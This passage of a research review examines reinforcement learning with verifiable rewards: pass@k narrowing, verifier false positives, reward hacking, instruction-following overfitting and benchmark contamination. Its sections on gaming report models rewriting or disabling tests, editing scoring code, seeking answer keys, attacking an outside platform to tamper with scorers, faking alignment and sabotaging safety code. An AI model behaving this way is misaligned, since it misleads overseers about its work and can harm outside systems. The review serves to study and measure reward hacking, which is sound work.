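Yao and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sets of results by dividing training into two stages. In their toy example, a policy chooses between a familiar option that earns a reward, an unfamiliar one that earns a larger reward, and a worthless one that earns nothing. At first the policy almost never samples the unfamiliar option, so the familiar one gains probability at the expense of the worthless one. Once the policy is nearly certain to choose the familiar option, that option's reward is almost equal to the mean and its advantage is close to zero. If the policy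 then samples the unfamiliar option, that option gets a positive advantage and the familiar one a negative advantage, so probability starts to shift towards the unfamiliar option. A run would therefore show only narrowing if it stopped early, but could show expansion if it continued for long enough.

The example works because the unfamiliar option earns more. With a pass/fail reward, two methods that are always correct earn the same, so the reward doesn't favour the rarer one. Expansion is still possible if the familiar method sometimes fails. A method that succeeds in 95% of attempts earns more on average than one that succeeds in 60%. But if the model uses the better method only once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain it, so the shift could take a very long time to begin.

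They tested a different remedy on models of 7 and 3 billion parameters, updating them only on rollouts that scored below average. This makes failures less likely without directly making the most common successes more likely. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@256 was 46.7% both before training and after ordinary GRPO, but 66.7% after training with the new method. Pass@1 was about the same for the two trained versions. The competition has only 30 problems, so the improvement was from 14 solved to 20. Chen and colleagues tested the same untrained model on the same problems and got 53.3%, or 16 solved, so differences of one or two problems between such studies mean little.

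*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers another explanation, that fine-tuning before RLVR causes the narrowing. If a model has already seen correct solutions to the training questions, reinforcement learning may have little left to do except make them more likely. The paper reports that reinforcement learning started directly from a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. However, the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had also gone straight from pretraining to RLVR, and the range of problems they could solve still narrowed. The gain at 32 attempts might also disappear at several hundred.

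Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object to pass@k itself because it counts an attempt as a success even if the right answer came from faulty reasoning. They introduced CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. Checking so many solutions by hand would have been impractical, so they had a model with 8 billion parameters judge each one several times.

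They applied the new measure to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and to the version that DAPO's developers had trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. Its lead was small on two easier benchmarks, and it had no lead on Minerva. Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas the training had used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

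These results depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues inspected some of its verdicts by hand and agreed that the errors it had found were real, but a judge might also reject valid solutions that are terse or messy, as base models' solutions often are. Yue and colleagues had also checked reasoning by hand, after removing AIME 2024 problems that were easy to guess. They found at least one sound solution for five out of six of the hardest problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model still solved. Lucky guesses therefore explain some of the base models' success at large k, but probably not all of it.

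Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, sound reasoning has a positive advantage on average, even though the verifier checks only the answer. The effect stops when every answer is correct. After about 400 steps, the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time, but the judge still found errors in about 30% of the solutions to a typical one of these questions. Training could not remove these errors because there was no difference in reward left.

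Programs are better evidence here because it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with a version further trained with RLVR. On most editions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, the RLVR version scored higher even at large k. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with another 7-billion-parameter model on one of the same editions. The two studies used different starting models and training recipes, so narrowing does not seem to be an unavoidable result of RLVR.

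The largest reported expansion comes from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, they sampled 256 attempts at each training problem to find those at or just beyond the limit of the model's ability, fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions to such problems written by a teacher model, and then ran ordinary GRPO. Averaged over the models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 test problems that the base models had never solved, 226 became solvable, but the models lost 38 problems they had solved before, so the number of unsolved problems fell only to 350.

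This doesn't show that rewards alone can expand what a model can do, because the teacher's solutions came from outside the model. It agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation adds abilities, and it suggests that a few dozen well-chosen examples may be enough to do so. But the baseline scores are suspiciously low. Three of the five base models scored 0.0% at pass@1 on AIME 2024, including the model that Wen and colleagues used to judge mathematical reasoning. Such a model should solve some of these problems, so the test settings may have cut its answers short or rejected their format. Some of the gain could then come from learning to finish an answer in the required form.

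### What pass@k measures when k is large

Yue and colleagues treat pass@k at large k as the limit of what a model can do, but this limit depends on k, the number of attempts. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually solve any problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the 128 to 1,024 attempts they allow are still realistic.

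Guessing is already a problem in that range. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. A base model that can rule out implausible answers would do better.

A correct solution that appears once in a thousand attempts is also of little use unless something can pick it out. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a thousand attempts and keep the one that passes. Someone who wants legal advice can't do that, and would much rather have the model with the higher pass@1. The narrowing therefore does the most harm on tasks that a program can check, which are also the tasks where RLVR raises pass@1 the most.

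The distinction between adding an ability and making one reliable is also less clear on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the model must get all of them right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will finish about one attempt in 55 million. If training raises the rate to 98% per step, it will finish 36% of its attempts. The base model could already do each step, but nobody would say it could do the whole task, and a test with 256 or 1,024 attempts would almost certainly record the task as unsolved. Most of the experiments on narrowing used competition problems with fairly short solutions, where this effect is weaker.

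The sceptical view still has support. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the internals of models instead of counting solved problems, and concludes that RLVR changes the probabilities of the final outputs but not how the model represents arithmetic errors. Representing arithmetic errors is a narrow part of a model's reasoning, and a change in output probabilities is enough to produce the improvement in the 50-step example.

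It is uncertain how far this applies to frontier systems. Most public experiments use models with at most 32 billion parameters, because RLVR is expensive, and Chen and colleagues say their findings still need testing at larger scales. AI systems have since proved theorems that had been open for decades, so they can do more than repeat solutions from their training text. But RLVR's contribution can't be determined from these proofs alone. The underlying base models are far stronger than those in the public experiments, and a system that makes many attempts and keeps whatever a proof checker accepts can succeed with a method it rarely finds. To isolate RLVR's contribution, a developer would have to test the base model on the same theorems with the same number of attempts.

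For that kind of search, variety among the attempts can matter more than the success rate of a single attempt. Developers can preserve some of this variety by stopping training early. Chen and colleagues found that stopping after 5 passes through the training problems instead of 20 kept most of the gain in pass@1 and recovered much of the loss in pass@256. Their own method, which trains mostly on problems the model has not yet solved, matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, but its pass@1 was up to 2.5 points lower than with ordinary GRPO on the two benchmarks where narrowing was otherwise easiest to see.

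## Gaming of tests and other checks

Even a verifier that never makes a mistake can narrow a model's range of solutions, but one that does make mistakes can also train the model to do something other than the intended task. The most important mistakes are false positives, in which the verifier accepts an attempt that doesn't do the task. For example, a program might pass three weak tests but fail on other inputs, or it might pass because the model rewrote the tests. Training uses only the reward, so it reinforces these programs just as it would a correct one.

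### How false positives spread

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, divide a model's attempts into correct ones, with probability p_G, false positives, with probability p_H, and attempts that the verifier rejects. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct attempt. The expected reward is then p_G + p_H, and the hacked share, meaning the fraction of accepted attempts that are false positives, is

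q = p_H / (p_G + p_H).

The reward depends only on the sum, so it can rise while true success falls.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True success (p_G) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| False positives (p_H) | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Measured reward (p_G + p_H) | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Hacked share (q) | 0.20 | 0.73 |

In this example, someone watching only the reward would think the model had become more than twice as good. If the hacked share had stayed at 0.20, true success would have risen to 0.44. The shift towards false positives reduced that figure by 0.29, which was more than the whole gain.

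It isn't obvious why the false positives should come to outnumber the correct attempts here, which start out four times as common and earn the same reward. On a single problem, updates favour the more common of two rewarded solutions, so the false positives' share of rewarded attempts would grow only if it were already above one half.

Suppose instead that one trick works on n equally hard problems, each of which needs its own solution. Training on one problem strengthens only that problem's solution, but it strengthens the trick for all n. The hacked share then grows whenever it is above 1/(n + 1). With n = 18, this threshold is about 0.05, so a share of 0.20 grows. The table shows the results of training on 18 such problems, assuming the logit for wrong answers stays fixed. True success rises from 0.20 to 0.21, then falls to 0.15 by the time the reward reaches 0.55.

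Moya and colleagues found similar paths in simulations. When the hacked share started at 0.1, true success rose along with the reward. When the share started at 0.3, true success rose and then fell, and when the share started at 0.5, true success fell throughout.

The researchers also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task that required replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned the full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were correct and 30% were false positives, meaning wrong answers that the verifier would accept. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test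 prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows how far this process can go, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens, because the researchers built the flaw and taught the model to use it.

Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect false positives from the verifier's own records, because the prompts, responses and rewards would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Finding them takes information from outside the verifier, such as a person checking a sample of accepted answers.

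### Listing cases instead of finding a rule

A model can game a verifier without touching any test files. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, labels some eastbound and the others westbound, and asks for a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car." The usual verifier checks that the rule gives every train the correct label. But a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, even though the prompt asks for the underlying pattern.

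To tell the two apart, Helff and colleagues checked every answer twice. The second check, which they call isomorphic verification, renames the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other attributes. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

The test had 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. The models produced 498 shortcuts, 458 of them in the harder half. Every shortcut came from a model that was trained with RLVR or that the researchers presume was, since OpenAI does not publish its training methods. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the other models without RLVR produced none, even though they failed almost all of the hardest puzzles.

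However, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, an open model trained with RLVR, took no shortcuts. OLMo 3.1, a later version of the 32-billion-parameter model with the same setup but more RLVR, took 13. GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, accounted for 368, so most of the total came from one model.

More reasoning also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini produced 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The table shows results on the hardest 250 puzzles. Its last column is the sum of the first two, which is roughly the score the ordinary verifier would give.

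| Model | Found a rule | Took a shortcut | Apparent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | under 1% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The ordinary verifier would rank GPT-5 nano first, although it found a rule for only 3% of the puzzles. The results for GPT-5 mini are more mixed, because extra reasoning raised its rate of real solutions as well as its rate of shortcuts. Helff and colleagues suggest that models take shortcuts when finding a rule becomes too hard. Difficulty can't be the full explanation, since at low effort GPT-5 mini failed 92% of these puzzles without taking any shortcuts. It may need longer reasoning to find the shortcut.

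Finished models differ in too many ways for such a comparison to establish the cause, so Helff and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. One copy was rewarded according to the ordinary check and the other according to the stricter check with new names. The first copy's scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. Its score on the ordinary check then kept climbing while its score on the stricter one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the second copy, the gap stayed close to zero.

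This is good evidence that the ordinary verifier caused the shortcuts in that model. The evidence comes from one run with each verifier and one family of puzzles, in which listing the cases is an unusually easy way to pass. It is still unknown whether models take the same kind of shortcut in mathematics or scientific reasoning.

### Where the habit comes from

Training can reward a trick only if the model tries it, so Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied where the first attempts come from. Their task is a number game in which the model uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both. The reward depends on whether the test passes. A separate check, not used in training, compares the answer with the original problem, so the researchers know exactly how often the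 model cheats.

Eight models with no special preparation were first trained with RLVR. Two learned to cheat by exploiting a loophole, while the other six got better at the real task even though the same loophole was open to them throughout.

Then they added a common preparatory step, fine-tuning the models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers often do. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, so about 1.2% of the examples were hacks. The models hardly ever cheated right after the fine-tuning. During RLVR, several that had not previously learned to cheat did so within 100 steps, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ended up cheating in 96% of its attempts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model still did not learn to cheat, and some smaller models learned to do so only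 modestly.

When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples before fine-tuning the Qwen model, the same RLVR produced almost no cheating, and true success reached about 78%. That model's cheating therefore depended on the few bad examples. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), from a separate group, used the same environment with a larger share of bad examples (10%) and also reports that a model trained with ordinary RLVR quickly learned to exploit the reward.

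Fine-tuning introduced a rare behaviour into the policy, and training on the reward then made it common. The fine-tuned Qwen model cheated by disabling the test, whereas a smaller model that had learned to cheat through RLVR alone changed the problem.

The cheating also carried over to other tasks. After training on the number game, Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the models problems from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with some of the tests visible. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model judged to be cheating rose from 4% to 41% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another. The monitor's agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increase is too large to be explained by the monitor's errors. The models had learned to disable the tests in the number game, but on HumanEval they mostly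 wrote the expected answers into their code, so they had apparently learned something more general than one way of cheating.

### Which errors do damage

Many false positives in real test suites are programs with unintentional bugs that pass weak tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit by Rajan in which between 25% and 28.5% of the tasks examined in two public coding benchmarks accepted at least one wrong solution. The audit didn't test whether training on such errors harms a model, so Zhang ran that experiment.

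Zhang used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained one version of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with rewards based on the original tests and another with rewards based on the generated tests. Both versions trained on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, with five runs each. Before collecting the data, Zhang set the main comparison and how large a difference would count as harmful.

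The version with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On held-out problems, where Zhang scored both versions with the extra tests, it was only 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. The weak tests inflated the measured reward without detectably harming the model's ability, though the comparison could have missed a difference of half a point.

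Zhang then checked all 2,821 false positives in the main experiment. About 48% were programs with real bugs. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or inputs that the problem did not allow. The rate of false positives did not grow during training, and untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Sampling 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model was enough to predict which problems would produce false positives. On the problems this check flagged, 46% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2% on the others.

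Zhang concludes that the weak tests let existing errors through and did not teach the model new ones. The contrast with Countdown-Code makes sense if the main danger is a trick that works on every problem. An accidental bug that passes the tests on one problem is not reinforced by the others. In the largest leak that Zhang examined, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so training had not converged on any one of them. The pattern of false positives was similar in two other families of small models, but it may not hold for larger models or much longer runs.

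The direction of a verifier's errors also matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a model explain the decisions of an access policy. The policy allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and the model has to name the features that led to a decision. The features have only 124,416 combinations, so a program can work out the real reasons and score every answer exactly. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against this exact score and against several worse verifiers, recording the exact score throughout.

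Training on the exact score raised the true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. One of the worse verifiers checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. It scored explanations too high on average because it did not penalize irrelevant features. The model learned to name almost every feature. In one late example, it named eight when three would have been enough. The verifier gave a score of 0.940, but the true score had fallen to 0.667.

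Other faults had different effects. A verifier that checked only whether the model had stated the right decision soon gave every attempt full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps had no training signal. Frequent random errors about which features an explanation had named lowered the true score. A verifier with one rule missing from its copy of the policy gave scores that were much too low but did no measurable harm. It still ranked the explanations in nearly the right order, which matters most when the trainer compares attempts within a group. A verifier's error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage it will do. It matters more whether the verifier gives higher scores to worse answers that the model can easily produce.

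The optimistic verifier did some harm in all ten further runs with different models and settings, and in seven the effect was larger than two standard errors. But the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

### Gaming in deployed models

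By 2025, outside evaluators were catching the leading models gaming tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, when tested on software and AI research tasks, altered scoring code or looked for stored answers. It did so in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task it did so in every run. METR suggested that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring function, although those tasks were also harder.

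o3 seemed to understand what people wanted. After it produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On one task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. METR was not training o3, so the model earned no reward for its scores in these tests. METR took the behaviour as evidence of what o3 had learned in earlier training.

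Cheating is hard to count on ordinary tasks because somebody has to inspect the successful attempts. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making programming tasks impossible. It changes the tests to contradict the written description, and instructs the model to follow the description and report any faulty tests. No honest solution can pass, so the pass rate measures how often the model cheats.

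ImpossibleBench alters the tests in coding tasks so that a model can pass only by violating the task's instructions. One version of each task set changes a single expected result, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. On tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time in the first version and 54% in the second. On LiveCodeBench, which has short competition problems, it cheated on only 2.9% of tasks in the first version.

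Small changes to the setting greatly changed how often models cheated. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, while o3's rate fell from above 85% to 33%. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help on SWE-bench, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but somewhat lowered performance on the original tasks. Cheating rates therefore depend on the setting, and rates measured on impossible tasks are weak evidence of how often a model cheats when it could solve the task honestly.

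According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the AI safety organisation MIRI, recounts METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. It also describes runs of a web-search test in which the same model identified the benchmark and looked for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts to do this and sixteen failures.

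OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then set a record for cheating among the public models METR had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. These numbers don't form a trend. The 0.7% for o3 is a share of all runs, the 16% is a share of apparent successes, and the 80% is a share of all attempts, successful or not, on one difficult benchmark. The models also faced longer and harder tasks in 2026 than in 2025.

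Some models seem to have learned to reason about their graders. OpenAI writes that several frontier models, at intermediate stages of training, reason explicitly and unprompted about what the grader will reward. Its evidence includes the 2026 system cards for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' reasoning. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents' most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation scored them so that they could trick or tamper with the scorer.

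Learning to game tests may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks. According to a summary by Khalifa and colleagues, these models pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings. In a follow-up from Anthropic, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a Claude Opus-class model on 80 real training environments with known loopholes. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, which it had never done before this training. It appeared aligned in tests with no obvious grader, so an ordinary evaluation could easily miss the change. The researchers chose these environments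 because they were hackable, and present the result as a plausible outcome if a developer made no serious effort to prevent hacking.

### Effects on the capability profile

Gaming can stop a model from developing the skill that a task was meant to teach. In Countdown-Code, some models started cheating after their real progress stalled, while others abandoned correct methods they had been using. GRPO then makes recovery difficult. If a model cheats successfully in 96% of its attempts, at least 72% of groups of eight attempts will contain only accepted ones and produce no update. In most of the remaining groups, the update lowers the probability of honest attempts that failed.

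Gaming can also make a weak skill look strong. GPT-5 nano, for example, appeared to score 77% on the hardest train puzzles. The same problem affects METR's time horizon, the most widely used measure of progress on long tasks. METR estimates GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treats the model's cheating, and The Decoder reports that METR considers neither figure reliable. A profile based on the higher figure would show the model performing far better at software work than at tasks that people judge by hand, but much of that gap might not exist.

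The two effects need not occur together. Zhang's weak tests inflated the reward by more than eight points but left real ability almost unchanged. Evaluators can remove much of the inflation by inspecting successful runs and discarding those in which the model cheated, as METR does, though they will miss some cheating.

Some checkable tasks are easier to game than others. Khalifa and colleagues note that matching a final answer in mathematics leaves no obvious loophole, because the check and the goal are nearly the same. The exception is when a model reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning, which Wen and colleagues found to be common. An agent working on a software project may be able to read the tests, edit them or infer how the scorer works. High scores on long programming tasks therefore need closer inspection than high scores on mathematics problems, even though programs can check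 both. Models can also game the rubric rewards used to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks.

Developers have a commercial reason to fix reward hacking, because customers don't want code that only looks finished. But Anthropic says reducing it becomes harder as models advance. The company has renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that encourage bad behaviour.

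## Overfitting to graded tasks

A model can do every graded task without cheating and still have a narrower skill than its score suggests. It may have learned the particular tasks it trained on, or learned to satisfy one type of check. The score may also be too high because the test problems were in the training data, or because the developer tested the model under easier conditions than the models it was compared with. In all these cases the model scores well but does worse than expected elsewhere, so extra tests are needed to tell the causes apart.

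### From 25 checkable instructions to 58 new ones

People often attach requirements to a request, such as a word limit or a phrase that must appear. IFEval, the most popular test of whether models meet such requirements, uses 25 types that a short program can check. By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) introduced IFBench, a test with 58 new types that a program can also check, such as a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models, scored below 50% on IFBench.

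Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's 25 types of requirement. The low scores on IFBench don't prove this by themselves, because the researchers deliberately included challenging requirements in it, and a model trained on neither list would probably score lower on IFBench too.

The training experiments in "Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following" are better evidence. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on 29 new types of constraint, none of which appears in IFBench, plus a varying number of IFEval's own types. The model did best on IFEval when trained on all 25 of IFEval's types. The number of IFEval types made less difference to its IFBench score, so part of what the model learned from them was specific to those types.

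Models can also overfit to the particular values they trained on. In one experiment, the training prompts set a limit between 20 and 40 sentences, and the test prompts set one between 1 and 20. Models trained on such non-overlapping values consistently scored lower than models trained on the same range as the test. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the test range, and often better.

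The table shows the main results for Tülu 3. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model rates answers to general requests.

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Released model, after its original RLVR stage | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| After RLVR on more varied requirements instead | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

The varied training raised the IFBench score by 19 points, although the model had not practised any of those 58 types. RLVR can therefore teach a fairly general skill if the training tasks are varied enough. Putting several requirements in one prompt also helped, and training on up to five or six worked best even though the test prompts have at most three. *VerIF* (2025) reports that training on only five types of requirement improved results on most IFEval types, including some not in the training set. According to *LIFT* (2026),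 two later projects found that the gains from rewards based on expert-written criteria also carried over to new instruction-following tests.

However, the same team wrote both IFBench and the 29 training types. It aimed the training types at skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying, and IFBench tests those skills too. The gain might be smaller on a benchmark that another team wrote.

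The drop on AlpacaEval 2 shows a different problem. The trained model tended to put the checkable requirements ahead of the request itself. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required an answer of at least 972 words that included certain keywords. The model printed the keywords in bold over and over instead of solving the problem. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a reward model's score to the verifier's. This brought AlpacaEval 2 back up to 31.6, but IFBench reached only 30, so the change lost about three quarters of the gain on new requirements.

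### Unequal tests and leaked problems

A model that solves each problem in a test 30% of the time has a pass@4 of 76%. Comparing that with a base model's single-attempt score would show a gain of 46 points even if the two models were identical.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that mismatches like this have inflated many reported gains. They retested widely cited models under matched conditions, with the same verifier and family of prompts, and averaged the scores from 32 single attempts per problem. The table gives some of the results.

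| Model | Test | Published score | Score when retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 (1.5 billion parameters) | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 (1.5 billion) | AIME 2024 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris (7 billion) | AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| Polaris (7 billion) | AMC 2023 | 89.0 | 93.6 |
| DAPO (32 billion) | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 51.6 |

Of the 14 comparisons that Tu and colleagues list, the published score was higher in eight and lower in six, and it was about two points higher on average. They estimate that random variation and sampling settings alone can move an AIME score by 3 to 5 points, which makes them a much less likely explanation for a drop as large as Open-RS3's than for the smaller changes. The Polaris developers also averaged their AIME score over 32 attempts, so the number of attempts can't explain Polaris's drop. Other settings, such as the prompt, must have mattered.

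A lower score for the trained model doesn't always mean a smaller gain, because the published score for the base model may be wrong too. The 0.0% baselines in the curriculum experiment by Cai and colleagues may be an example.

Tu and colleagues call RLVR effective and ready for use where programs can check results. But they want researchers to treat large reported gains in reasoning as provisional until they have matched the testing conditions, tracked how often each model declines to answer, and checked the training data for test problems or their answers (contamination).

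Researchers tested for contamination by showing models only the first 80% of a problem's text and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer 58% of the time on MATH-500, an older set of competition problems, but never on AIME 2025, which was new. Two other Qwen models had similar results, while a Llama model scored 2.8% on MATH-500 and 0% on AIME 2025.

This is strong evidence that the Qwen models had seen many of the older problems, but the comparison isn't perfect, because AIME problems are much harder and a model that can't solve the full problem won't solve a truncated one. As a control, Tu and colleagues used factual questions with the last fifth removed. The largest Qwen model completed 23% of them exactly and the Llama model 20%, so Qwen's large advantage in mathematics doesn't seem to come from being better at completing text in general.

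Contamination matters for RLVR because many public experiments, including most of those on narrowing, use Qwen models. If a model has weakly memorized an answer, RLVR can raise its score by making it give that answer more often, and the gain looks just like better reasoning.

Programming benchmarks have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and a model passes if its change to the code satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model's written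 reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

The benchmark also had errors that lowered scores. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct solutions.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that passes 80% of the tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, and others require details that a model would have to guess or remember. Part of the rise in the pass rate is therefore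 poor evidence of better programming, though these figures don't show how much.

### Whether code that passes is good enough to use

Even sound tests may cover only part of what makes code good. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines how much SWE-bench's tests leave out. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of its issues. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the tests.

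The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To account for this strictness or inconsistency, METR divided every model's approval rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 points lower under the maintainers' standard than under the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

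Maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not really fix the issue, and others fixed it but broke other code. These are ordinary false positives, because the tests missed a fault. The remaining rejections were mostly for quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the approval rate hardly rose, but many attempts that would have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

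METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the problems. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet.

It is also unclear whether RLVR caused the gap. If training on tests improves a model's ability to pass them more than its ability to write good code, the gap should grow over time. Approval rates did rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

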